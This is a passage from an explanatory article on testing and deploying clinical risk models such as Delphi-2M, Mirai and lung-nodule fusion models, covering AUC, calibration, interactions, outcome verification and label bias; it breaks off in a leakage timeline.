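# Clinical risk models that outperform rules physicians can state: how to test them, explain them and decide on their use

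## Risk models, statable rules and interactions

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that estimates, from a patient's data, the probability of a given outcome within a given time, such as a 3% chance of breast cancer within five years or a 28% chance of an unplanned hospital admission within six months. Hospitals and family doctors use these models to find patients who need attention, decide whom to see first and plan care. The older models are short formulas that medical societies print in their guidelines. Many newer ones are programs fitted to large collections of patient records or images, and some of these predict disease better than any short rule a physician could write down. No clinician can summarise how these programs combine their inputs, so hospitals and regulators have to decide whether to use them without that summary.

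The natural alternative to such a program is a statable rule, meaning a score, checklist or guideline criterion that a physician can write down and apply without the program. Points scores are the simplest. A clinic might give its older patients one point each for a recent fall, poor eyesight and taking sedatives, and refer anyone with two points to a physiotherapist. Guideline criteria can be more elaborate. In *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?*, Weng, Reps and colleagues (2017) used a 2013 equation from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association as their baseline. The equation calculates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from eight facts (sex, age, smoking, diabetes, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment and two cholesterol values). Applying it takes a calculator, but the coefficients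 are published, so anyone can check the result.

### AUC, calibration and thresholds

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model gave risks of 9% and 4% to two patients who later had a heart attack, and 6%, 3% and 2% to three who stayed well. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the model ranks every pair correctly except the sick patient at 4% and the healthy one at 6%. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Weng and colleagues, using UK family practice records, found an AUC of 0.728 for the guideline equation and 0.764 for a neural network, the best of four machine-learning methods.

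AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If every risk in the example were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the first patient would be told 0.9% instead of 9%. Jones, Costa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Predicting hospital and emergency department utilization among community-dwelling older adults* that AUC does not respond to how well the predicted probabilities are calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 women a risk of 2%, about 20 of them should develop the disease in the stated period; if 40 do, the model has predicted only half their real risk. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Of the home-care patients whom Jones and colleagues studied in Ontario, 28% had an unplanned hospital admission within six months. A model that gave every one of them a risk of 28% would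 match the overall frequency exactly and have an AUC of 0.5.

A risk threshold is the level of risk at which somebody acts. The cardiology guideline sets it at 7.5% for starting statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Weng and colleagues counted 7,404 patients with cardiovascular disease in their test group. The guideline equation put 4,643 of them (62.7%) above the threshold and the neural network 4,998 (67.5%), with about 350 fewer false alarms among those who stayed well. Even so, only 18.4% of the people whom the network flagged had an event. (Their counts do not quite add up. They report 24,970 events in all and 19,487 in the training group, which leaves 5,483 for the test group and not 7,404, so the percentages deserve some caution.)

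The choice of threshold is a judgement about harm that no model can supply. Someone who treats at a risk of exactly 7.5% accepts treating about 12 people who would have stayed well without treatment for each one who would not.

### Interaction, and the scale it depends on

An interaction occurs when the effect of one input on risk, measured on a stated scale, depends on the value of another input. The scale is easy to overlook, which causes a good deal of confusion.

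Suppose a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two risk factors, 2% of people with only factor A and 3% of people with only factor B. If neither factor changes the other's effect, one way to calculate the risk for a person with both is to add the two increases to the 1% baseline. A adds one percentage point and B adds two, which makes 4%.

Medical statisticians more often work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Factor A raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which multiplies them by about 2.02, and factor B multiplies them by about 3.06. Applying both to the baseline gives odds of about 0.0625, a risk of about 5.9%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which is why it is usually called "independence on the log-odds scale". In its plain form, logistic regression, the standard tool for yes/no outcomes in medicine, is an additive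 model, meaning that it sums one term per input on the log-odds scale and has no interactions on that scale.

Whether the two factors interact therefore depends both on what happens to people with both and on how one counts:

| Observed risk with both factors | Counting in risks | Counting in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | no interaction | interaction: odds a third below the prediction |
| 5.9% | interaction: 1.9 points above the sum | no interaction |
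| 12% | interaction: 8 points above the sum | interaction: odds about 2.2 times the prediction |

Two researchers with the same patients can thus disagree about whether an interaction exists and both be right. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call interactions that come and go with the choice of scale "removable". Even the 12% is removable in principle, because some stretched scale would make it a plain sum, though nobody uses such a scale. A reversal is not removable, because if A raised the risk in people without B and lowered it in people with B, no stretching could make the two effects add up.

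An interaction alone does not make a rule impossible to state. For example, a card can convey a whole interaction by giving factor A one point and factor B two, then listing risks of 1%, 2%, 3% and 12% for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The cardiology equation contains several interactions, including those between age and cholesterol and between age and smoking.

Reversals are a bigger problem for simple scores. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* describes an example with two cues. Used alone, the first cue is right 70% of the time and the second has no predictive value. But the first cue is right 90% of the time when the second takes one value, and no better than chance when it takes the other. Anyone who screens inputs one at a time would discard the second cue.

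### Why nobody can state the rule

When physicians say that a model's rule "cannot be put into words", they may mean one of three things, and a committee should find out which.

One difficulty is the number of possible interactions. Twenty yes/no items in a record give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 quadruples, any of which might interact. Each could be written on a card, but nobody could read them all, let alone apply them in a consultation.

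Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, measured how many interacting variables people can handle at once. They showed 30 academics, all experienced with this kind of data, bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics, such as preferences for fresh or frozen cakes. Participants had to complete a verbal description beside each graph so that it matched the bars. The graphs showed interactions between two, three, four or five variables. Interactions suit this test because people cannot solve them piece by piece. For example, whether the preference for fresh cake is stronger for carrot than for chocolate may depend on a third variable, and that dependence may vary with a fourth. In the crucial comparisons, the experimenters kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could, so that problems with more variables would not be harder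 just because they were longer.

Participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. One participant said, "I kept losing information," according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study.

The limit applies to what a person can hold in mind at once, on unfamiliar material. The sample was small, at thirty people, and the design deliberately stopped them from grouping several facts into one, as experts routinely do (for example, "looks septic"). Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store of working memory in young adults at three to five meaningful items, and a group of facts can count as one item. The experiment therefore does not rule out a cardiologist using five facts, but it makes it unlikely that she could follow five that all modify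 one another unless somebody had already grouped them for her. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford worried that an overloaded worker may quietly switch to a simpler version of the task and decide wrongly.

Rules for reading images can also be hard to state because there are no words for some patterns. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) retells a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. When someone asked why he took a certain shadow for a metastasis, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammograms, may respond to textures for which radiology has no term. In that case, no one could write its rule on the card, even if only one pattern mattered.

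Readers may also apply existing terms inconsistently. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, experimenters paired difficult chest films with made-up clinical histories, some suggesting bronchiolitis and some suggesting a normal child. The history changed both the diagnosis and the features the radiologists reported on the film. A rule such as "if you see this feature, add a point" depends on readers identifying the feature the same way whatever they already suspect.

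The third obstacle is elapsed time. A former smoker's risk of lung cancer falls gradually with the years since the last cigarette, so recording only "ex-smoker" omits much of the relevant information. A written rule has to divide this gradual decline into bands. Suppose each of the twenty items can be absent, or have occurred in the past month, the past year, the past five years or earlier. A pair of items then has 25 possible states instead of four, and the 190 pairs together have 4,750 instead of 760. The bands also discard differences in timing within each band, which a program that reads dates can keep.

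Analysts can sometimes cut a long list of combinations down to the few that matter, and they can approximate a time curve in a table. But they can't include an unnamed pattern in a written rule until someone learns to see it and names it.

### Clinical judgement against simple sums

Psychologists argued about much of this long before computers analysed mammograms. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared trained people's forecasts with those of a statistical formula. The formulas did better. Clinicians replied that they read configurations, meaning that they interpret each fact in light of the others, and that no sum can do this.

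Meehl chose a task on which that reply should have held. Clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differ in the pattern of their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and hardly at all in any single score. He collected the profiles of 861 patients and had 29 clinical psychologists rate each one. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports that the typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the best psychologist's had 0.39. A formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44.

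Goldberg also fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. On average, the formula did slightly better (0.31) than the psychologist it imitated. He attributed this to people's bad days, which don't affect a formula. A year earlier, he had tried a range of configural methods on the same problem, including the Perceptron, an early neural network. According to the abstract, which Gray (2013) reprints, none of them improved on a simple linear function when he tested them on new cases.

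The evidence is more mixed on whether clinicians use the configurations they claim to use. Slovic and two colleagues found that radiologists judging gastric ulcers did read some signs in combination, but a simple sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their judgments. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, called the belief in complex strategies largely illusory.

Experts may respond to combinations of facts more than the variance explained suggests. In Slovic's study of two stockbrokers, combinations explained only 7% and 5% of the variance in their ratings, but accounted for 27% and 19% of the total effects when he measured how far each factor or combination shifted the average rating. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, Ganzach later reanalysed Meehl's data and found that formulas that include the scatter of scores within a profile fit the psychologists'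 ratings better than a linear formula. The psychologists were therefore probably responding to patterns, but this did not make them more accurate than a sum of the scores.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested a simpler sum that gave every standardised input the same weight instead of a fitted one. The sum still beat the judges, scoring 0.34 against 0.28 on the MMPI task and 0.60 against 0.33 where students at Illinois predicted other students' grades. Dawes thought that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it, and he gave a medical example. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a regression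 combined them.

Given this record, a hospital committee should be suspicious of any study that compares a complicated program only with unaided physicians, because simple sums beat physicians too. Weng and colleagues' result looks different when their neural network is compared with their logistic regression, which used 30 inputs instead of eight and reached an AUC of 0.760. The neural network added only 0.004. Jones and colleagues gained 1 to 2% in sensitivity and specificity when they replaced logistic regression with their best flexible method, and they considered the difference clinically negligible.

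But Dawes said that sums work provided that a higher value of each input means the outcome is more likely, whatever the other inputs are, and that a person has chosen and coded the inputs so that this holds. The 1-2-3-12% example meets this condition, so a points score can rank its four groups perfectly. A reversal does not meet it. Raw images don't meet it either, because no single pixel on a mammogram means higher risk whenever it is brighter, and nobody has coded the pixels into inputs that work this way.

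The early studies were also small. Dawes wanted 15 to 20 cases per input before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. A model with twenty items and all their pairs, triples and quadruples has 6,195 terms, so by that rough guide it would need about 93,000 to 124,000 patients. Goldberg found no useful configurations in his 861 profiles, which is good evidence about MMPI scores but weak evidence about mammograms.

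### Summarising and testing

A rule can be tested even if nobody can summarise it. If a hospital cannot say why a program put one woman's risk of cancer at 4% and another's at 1%, it can still store each prediction on the day of the mammogram and later check a cancer registry to see who fell ill. From those records it can compute the AUC, check whether about 4% of the women given a 4% risk developed cancer, and count the cases above any threshold. It can do the same for the best printed rule on the same women. Statisticians can also test formally for interactions without anyone having to name the pattern. Colleagues of the radiologist who said "Because it looks like it!" could have tested his judgement by counting how many of the shadows he identified turned out to be metastases. A rule that is easy to state can still fail, as the lore about MMPI profiles did.

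When a risk model can't be stated as a rule, people can't find its weaknesses by reading it. A cardiologist who sees that the guideline equation has no term for kidney disease knows, before any study, to be wary of using it for a patient on dialysis. Nobody can read a mammogram model this way, so a committee will learn of a weakness only if the test included the patients in whom it appears.

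## How a model combines history, timing and images

Designers usually publish a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations that turns its inputs into a risk. The architecture determines where the model combines a diagnosis, a date and a patch of an image. Two inputs can interact only if some step takes in both and does more than add their contributions. A committee can therefore see from the architecture which interactions are possible, but it needs tests on patients to find out whether any of them improve the predictions.

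### Diagnoses and dates: Delphi-2M

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases, mostly from the diagnoses already in their record. Delphi-2M is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. In Delphi-2M, most tokens are diagnoses, each pairing a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, with the patient's age in days when the diagnosis first entered the record. Sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol are also tokens, but the model uses them only as inputs.

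A hypothetical woman is diagnosed with asthma at 9, high blood pressure at 51 and type 2 diabetes at 58. GPT-2 would number these diagnoses one, two and three, which loses the 42 years between the first and the second. Delphi-2M replaces the position number with her age at each diagnosis, encoded using sine and cosine waves of several frequencies.

Her risk of most diseases rose during those 42 years, even though her record shows no diagnosis in them. The researchers therefore added "no event" tokens at random times to each person's record, one every five years on average, so that the model can update the risk as the person ages. A user can also insert one at today's date to get today's risk.

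The model turns each token into a list of 120 numbers, then updates the lists by a procedure called attention. For the diabetes token, it computes a score against each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in the contents of the earlier tokens in those proportions. It leaves out later tokens, and when it predicts a diagnosis it also leaves out tokens with the same date, so two codes from one hospital visit can't predict each other. A small network then transforms each list, and the model repeats both steps in 12 layers.

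Interactions can arise at both steps. The weights must sum to one, so each new diagnosis changes the weights of all the others. The small network is nonlinear, so its output is not a sum of separate contributions. An additive model would multiply this woman's rate of heart failure by one fixed factor for diabetes and another for high blood pressure. In Delphi-2M, the factor for diabetes can depend on her high blood pressure, her age at each diagnosis and how long ago each was made. Shmatko and colleagues found, for example, that septicaemia raised predicted mortality only briefly, whereas the effect of cancers faded with a half-life of several years. A conventional survival analysis of the same data showed the same pattern.

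The model outputs a daily rate for each disease and for death. It treats these events as competing, so whichever happens first becomes the next token. Suppose the woman's yearly rates are 0.02 for heart disease, 0.03 for kidney disease and 0.05 for everything else. They sum to 0.10, so the average wait for her next event is ten years, and the chance that it will be heart disease is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. The chance of some event within a year is 1 − exp(−0.10), about 9.5%. This arithmetic assumes that the rates stay constant until the next token, which is another reason for the "no event" tokens. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the diagnosis that came next, as ordinary GPT training does, and also for misjudging the wait.

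Dates can also mislead a model. The UK Biobank, the research cohort used to train Delphi-2M, enrolled volunteers mostly aged 40 to 70 and recorded their smoking, drinking and weight at enrolment. Nobody in the data died before enrolling, so a model given the true dates would associate being weighed with a sudden rise in mortality. To break this link, the researchers randomly shifted the dates of these records, by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They concede that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

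They trained the model on 402,799 Biobank participants and validated it on another 100,639. Among people of the same sex and similar age, the average AUC across diagnoses was about 0.76 for the next event and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. They then ran the model, without changing its parameters, on registry data from 1.93 million Danes. It predicted the diagnoses of 2017 from records up to the start of 2016 with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on the Biobank. The Danish registries have no data on smoking, alcohol or body mass index, which may account for some of the drop.

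This is a strong external validation, but Delphi-2M did not consistently beat simpler single-disease models. It did about as well as the usual clinical scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and worse for diabetes than HbA1c, a single blood test. It predicted death better than two standard comorbidity indices. A cardiology clinic would gain little accuracy from it, but it covers a thousand diseases without needing a blood sample. Some of its signal comes from how the Biobank gathered its records. For example, its predicted rate of septicaemia is eight times as high in people who have any other hospital data as in those who have none.

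### Mammograms: Mirai

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle. *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) describes Mirai, a model designed to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years from these four images.

An image encoder processes each of the four views separately and reduces it to a list of numbers. The encoder is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image and then over the results of earlier filters, so that later layers respond to larger patterns. A transformer, the type of network that uses attention, then combines the four lists into one for the whole examination. Interactions between neighbouring patches can arise in the encoder, but the model cannot compare views until it reaches the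 transformer, where a dense patch in the left breast could affect the result differently depending on whether the right breast has one too.

Many hospitals don't record family history, hormonal factors and the other inputs of Tyrer-Cuzick, the standard risk formula for breast cancer. Mirai therefore contains a module that predicts these factors from the mammogram. The model uses a hospital's recorded values when they are available and its own predictions otherwise. This allows it to run when values are missing, but a predicted family history adds no information beyond what is already in the image.

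The last module, the additive-hazard layer, produces the five yearly risk figures. According to MIT News' *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer*, Mirai's layer calculates each year's figure as an extension of the previous one. It adds an amount that cannot be negative, so the predicted risk never falls as the period gets longer. Separate models for two-year and five-year risk could contradict each other by giving a woman a higher risk over two years than over five. The layer also lets the researchers use data from women with short follow-up, since a woman followed for only three years still contributes to the first three figures.

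These yearly amounts are hazards only in a loose sense. In survival analysis, the hazard for year four is the risk among women still free of cancer at the end of year three. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) criticizes additive-hazard models for computing the yearly risks in parallel, without this condition. The running totals may still be well calibrated, but a hospital should check them at each horizon it plans to use, not only at five years.

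The other difficulty was that ordinary training gave inconsistent predictions before and after a hospital changed its mammography machines, MIT News reports. Yala and colleagues trained a second network to identify the machine from Mirai's internal numbers, and at the same time trained Mirai to prevent this. Without this adversarial training, a classifier could identify the machine from the risk scores alone with an AUC of 0.76. With it, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Both machines were made by Hologic, and the researchers did not test Mirai on a type of machine absent from its training data.

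Researchers trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital and compared it with Tyrer-Cuzick on 25,855 others. At five years, Mirai had an AUC of 0.76 and Tyrer-Cuzick 0.62. They also compared the two at a threshold, excluding cancers found within six months of the mammogram. Of the 441 examinations followed by cancer within five years, Mirai put 41.5% in the high-risk group and Tyrer-Cuzick 22.9%, with nearly the same share of false alarms. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Tyrer-Cuzick, because it used a lifetime-risk threshold for that model but counted only cancers within five years. A woman of 75 can have a high five-year risk and a modest lifetime risk because she has fewer years left. The difference in AUC does not depend on that threshold.

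Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.78 at the Karolinska hospital in Sweden and 0.79 at Chang Gung hospital in Taiwan. The same threshold behaved differently in each place, however. Without recorded risk factors, a cut-off of 2.6% picked up 39.7% of later cancers at MGH and only 26.0% at Karolinska, where it also raised fewer false alarms. (Later evaluations by other groups are a separate matter.)

Using the recorded risk factors made hardly any difference to Mirai's accuracy. The five-year AUC at MGH was 0.76 both with the recorded values and with values that Mirai predicted from the image. Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick therefore comes almost entirely from the mammogram, and there is no sign here that it depends on interactions between the image and the woman's history. The architecture also allows little interaction between them, because the risk factors are added only at the final layer,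 after the image has been processed.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion joins several kinds of data inside one model, and designs differ in how much calculation happens before and after the join. In late fusion, each source has its own complete model, and a final formula combines their scores. In early fusion, all the sources enter one network from the start. In intermediate fusion, each source has its own encoder, and a shared network processes the encoders' outputs.

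An example shows why this matters. A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest CT scan, which may be an early cancer or something harmless. Suppose that a nodule which has not grown carries a 5% risk of cancer, whether or not the patient has just had pneumonia. Growth without pneumonia means 40%. Growth just after pneumonia means only 8%, because the infection can leave a shadow of its own. (The figures are invented.)

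A late-fusion model that adds two scores on the log-odds scale has to give pneumonia one fixed effect, so it can't estimate both patients' risks correctly. To lower the estimate from 40% to 8% for the patient whose nodule has grown, it must divide the odds by about 7.7. The same division lowers the estimate for the patient whose nodule hasn't grown to 0.7%, when it should be 5%. If the model keeps that patient at 5%, the estimate for the patient with growth after pneumonia stays at 40%.

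A more flexible final formula could let the two scores interact, but only as totals. By then the record is a single number, in which a recent pneumonia may offset thirty years of smoking, so the formula cannot use either fact separately to adjust the risk it assigns to a growing shadow.

Early fusion has no such limit. *A Transformer-based representation-learning model with unified processing of multimodal input* (2023) describes a network that processes chest X-rays together with laboratory results, age, sex and up to 40 words of the patient's complaint. In principle, any word can change how the network interprets any part of the image. But researchers need patients with all of these data, and enough such patients to fit a very large number of possible combinations.

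Intermediate fusion can also capture interactions between sources, but only if the encoders preserve the relevant facts and at least one nonlinear step follows the join. If the shared part only adds the encoders' outputs, the sources do not interact on the scale of that sum. This design lets researchers train each encoder on patients for whom they have only one kind of data, who are much easier to find.

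### Scans, dates and records together

*Longitudinal Multimodal Transformer Integrating Imaging and Latent Clinical Signatures From Routine EHRs* (Li, Still and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses intermediate fusion to tell cancerous lung nodules from harmless ones. The model takes up to three CT scans, the time between them and the patient's health record.

A hypothetical patient, a 67-year-old former smoker, had CT scans 15 months ago, three months ago and today. The first two show the same small nodule, and today's shows a larger shadow there. Two months ago, her doctor diagnosed pneumonia and prescribed an antibiotic.

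The model first processes her record. It can use 9,195 variables, including billing codes, drugs, laboratory tests and demographic facts, and it converts each stream of events into a curve with a value for every day. For a test result, the curve interpolates between measurements. For a diagnosis, it estimates how frequently the code occurs around that day. The model then replaces each day's value with the average over the past 365 days. Her pneumonia curve is flat until two months ago and has risen by the time of today's scan. Because the averaging covers only about a year, a pneumonia four years ago with no later codes would have little effect on today's value.

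The model next compresses the 9,195 curves into 2,000 "clinical signatures". Li and colleagues derived these from the records of 288,428 patients with lung conditions, without labels showing who had cancer. They used independent component analysis, which represents many curves as weighted sums of fewer hidden sources, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. One signature might give large weights to pneumonia, cough, fluid around the lung and certain white blood cells. Our patient's value on it would be near zero at her first two scans and high today. This stage only forms weighted sums, so it introduces no interactions.

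An existing nodule-detection program picks out five small blocks from each CT scan, and a convolutional network turns them into a list of 320 numbers. Another layer reduces the 2,000 signature values for each scan date to a list of the same length. The patient is now represented by six lists, one for images and one for records on each of the three scan dates, and each list is labeled with its order and type.

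Attention combines the six lists, and this is where the time between scans comes in. The model multiplies the attention scores by a factor that falls with the number of days before the latest scan:

factor = 1 / (1 + exp(b × days − c))

Training determines b and c separately for each of the four sets of attention weights in a layer. With the invented values b = 0.01 and c = 3, the factor is 0.95 for today's scan, 0.89 for the scan three months ago and 0.18 for the one 15 months ago. If all six lists scored 2 before this adjustment, today's pair would receive 48% of the weight, the middle pair 42% and the oldest pair 10%. Without the factor, each pair would receive a third. The oldest scan always keeps some weight, because even a score of zero gives it a small share.

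In the shared layers, the high pneumonia value can change how the larger shadow affects the risk. If shadows of this kind after pneumonia were usually harmless in the training data, the model can give her a low risk and still give a high risk to a patient with the same three scans and no pneumonia. A late-fusion sum could separate these two patients only by also lowering the risk of patients whose nodules had not grown.

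Li and colleagues describe a real patient much like her, who turned out not to have cancer. A lesion had developed over three months. A version of the model that used only the scans put the probability of cancer at 0.40, while the full model put it at 0.005. The researchers think the likely reason is the patient's strongest signature, a new pattern of bacterial pneumonia. A version with the signatures but only one scan date gave 0.016, so in this case nearly all of the change came from the record rather than the earlier scan.

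The averages show the same thing. Li and colleagues evaluated six versions by cross-validation on 227 patients, 58 of whom had cancer according to their billing codes:

| Inputs | AUC, one scan date | AUC, up to three scan dates |
|---|---|---|
| CT only | 0.739 | 0.741 |
| CT and billing codes from the past year | 0.742 | 0.752 |
| CT and clinical signatures | 0.810 | 0.824 |

Adding signatures to one scan raised the AUC by 0.07. Adding earlier dates raised it by 0.014 when the model also used signatures and by almost nothing when it didn't. The comparison between signatures and billing codes mixes two changes, because the signatures also include drugs and laboratory tests.

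The small differences between versions of the model deserve little trust. The paper reports a 95% interval of 0.822 to 0.826 for the full model's AUC, which is implausibly narrow for 58 cancers. The interval appears to describe the precision of an average over 1,000 resamplings of the data. A standard formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.07 either way for the AUC itself. Comparisons between versions are more precise because they use the same patients, but a difference of 0.014 could still be due to chance. Earlier dates correctly moved 12 patients with cancer into a higher risk tier and wrongly moved two into a lower one. Among patients without cancer, they correctly moved 12 into a lower tier and wrongly moved 18 into a higher one.

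The study also does not show whether the model needed interactions between scan and record. The designers did not compare the model with a late-fusion sum of the same inputs, so signatures might have helped just as much if the model had only added them. They say the probabilities still need calibration before anyone can judge their clinical use.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer lung models still combine scans with records but join them in different ways. *DCAI* (July 2025) explains that clinical data are useful to add because a small or early nodule may have no distinctive features on CT. *CSF-Net* (2025) combines follow-up scans with clinical information and reports better results than existing methods on a dataset its designers derived from the NLST, a large American lung screening trial.

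*NAMD* (2026) presents a program for patients who have had only one scan. The program uses that scan and the patient's record to generate an artificial image of the nodule as it might look a year later, then uses the image to predict cancer. The image cannot contain any new fact about the patient, but it may still help because the program draws on pairs of real scans to estimate how such nodules tend to develop.

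*LUNG-KGMM* (2026) treats screening guidelines, which are rules physicians can state, as one more source of data. Guidelines already relate a nodule's size and appearance to other risk factors and to what doctors should do next, so a model that starts from them doesn't have to learn those relations from patient data. According to the review *Pulmonary nodules*, data added to any of these models must improve predictions repeatedly, in independent groups of patients and at thresholds that doctors use.

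In breast screening, the main change has been to use earlier mammograms, which Mirai does not use. *The LongiMam model* takes the current mammogram and up to four previous ones. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history*, combine a woman's successive mammograms to predict risk up to ten years ahead. *A new time-decay radiomics integrated network (TRINet) for breast cancer risk prediction* (2026) gives recent mammograms more weight, much as Li and colleagues did with CT scans, and keeps an additive-hazard layer.

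The largest of these efforts is NYU-DRP, which NYU Langone Health announced in September 2026. It uses several years of 3D mammograms, or tomosynthesis, which separates layers of tissue that overlap in an ordinary X-ray. The researchers developed it with 313,531 examinations from 161,165 women. In a test group far larger than that of Li and colleagues, NYU-DRP had a five-year AUC of 0.720, which the announcement describes as ranking women correctly 72% of the time. A version that used only the latest 3D examination reached 0.706, and a model for 2D mammograms reached 0.687. Including the earlier examinations therefore raised the AUC by 0.014, a small gain for the work of storing and processing years of images.

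In the comparison with Tyrer-Cuzick, the figures were 0.676 and 0.567, in 432 women. The researchers had matched women who developed cancer with women of similar age who did not. This removes the age differences that normally help a formula predict cancer, so neither figure applies to a clinic with women of all ages.

Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer, and some guidelines use it to decide who gets extra scans. NYU-DRP put 37.6% of the women with extremely dense breasts at average risk, and 0.7% of these developed cancer within five years. It put 15.5% of the women with fatty breasts at high risk, and 2.5% of these developed it. (AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, gives 39.7% and 0.8% for the dense group.) A criterion based on density alone would have ranked these two groups the wrong way round. But the groups are small, with about 15 cancers between them, and all the images came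 from Hologic machines.

Earlier mammograms might help a model predict cancer because they may show tissue changes that precede it. The Radiological Society of North America's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* (2026) describes a woman whose five-year risk score from a deep-learning program was 2.0 in 2015, 2.1 in 2018, 3.4 in 2019 and 3.6 in 2021. In 2022 it jumped to 15.3, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer. The slow rise up to 2021 may reflect such tissue changes. The jump in 2022 more likely reflects the tumour itself, in which case the program detected an existing cancer rather than predicting a future one.

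## Checking the outcomes and the dates

Counting the detection of an existing tumour as a correct prediction raises a study's reported AUC. Billing codes and test orders can inflate it similarly. Before a committee looks at accuracy, it should find out what the researchers counted as the disease and what data the model had at the index date, when it makes its prediction.

### What counts as a case

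An outcome is verified if a source independent of the model's inputs confirms it. For cancer, that source is usually a pathologist's report on a tissue sample, or a cancer registry whose staff check each case. Billing codes are much easier to obtain, but hospitals enter them to get paid, so a code for a disease may mean only that someone looked for it. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sleep apnoea, where a clinic needs the code to claim payment for the examination, whatever the result.

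The gap between diagnosis codes and cancer registries can be very wide. For *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (2023), Placido, Yuan and colleagues trained models on sequences of diagnosis codes from Denmark and from the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. In Denmark, 88% of the patients counted as cases also appeared in the national cancer registry. In the VA, only 32.4% of patients with a pancreatic cancer code appeared in its registry. The codes missed few real cases, since 94.9% of the cancers in the VA registry had one. But clinicians also entered the code by mistake for past cancers and for visits to check for the disease. Some of the unmatched veterans probably did have cancer and were treated elsewhere. The researchers therefore counted a veteran as a case only if both the codes and the registry recorded the cancer, and left out anyone who appeared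 in just one. A model trained on the VA codes alone would have partly learned to predict who gets checked for pancreatic cancer.

Even a perfect registry can't record a disease that nobody has looked for, and this causes verification bias. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with a cough and 1,000 without, and 20 in each group have an early lung cancer. Its doctors scan 80% of the patients who cough and 20% of the others. If the scans miss nothing, the records will show 16 cancers in the first group and four in the second. A model trained on these records learns that a cough quadruples the risk, although in this clinic it makes no difference, and testing the model on further records from the same clinic won't reveal the error. Long follow-up helps, because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and appear in a registry or on a death certificate.

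The bias can get worse once a hospital starts using the model. If the hospital offers MRI to the women with the highest Mirai scores, it will find small cancers among them that it would have missed in women with low scores, so Mirai will look more accurate than it is.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for illness. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so have higher costs. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues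 calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025). That paper compares three possible labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients and reports that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased label. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one program at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. The reasoning applies to any label that depends on access to care, including "admitted to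 hospital" and "diagnosed with".

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that it would not have when a hospital used it. It is easiest to see on a timeline. The patient here is invented:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | She tells her doctor that she has lost weight |
| 9 March | A CT scan shows a mass in her pancreas |
| 10 March | Her doctor orders a biopsy |
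| 16 March | A pathologist confirms cancer |
| 30 March | The hospital enters the diagnosis code |

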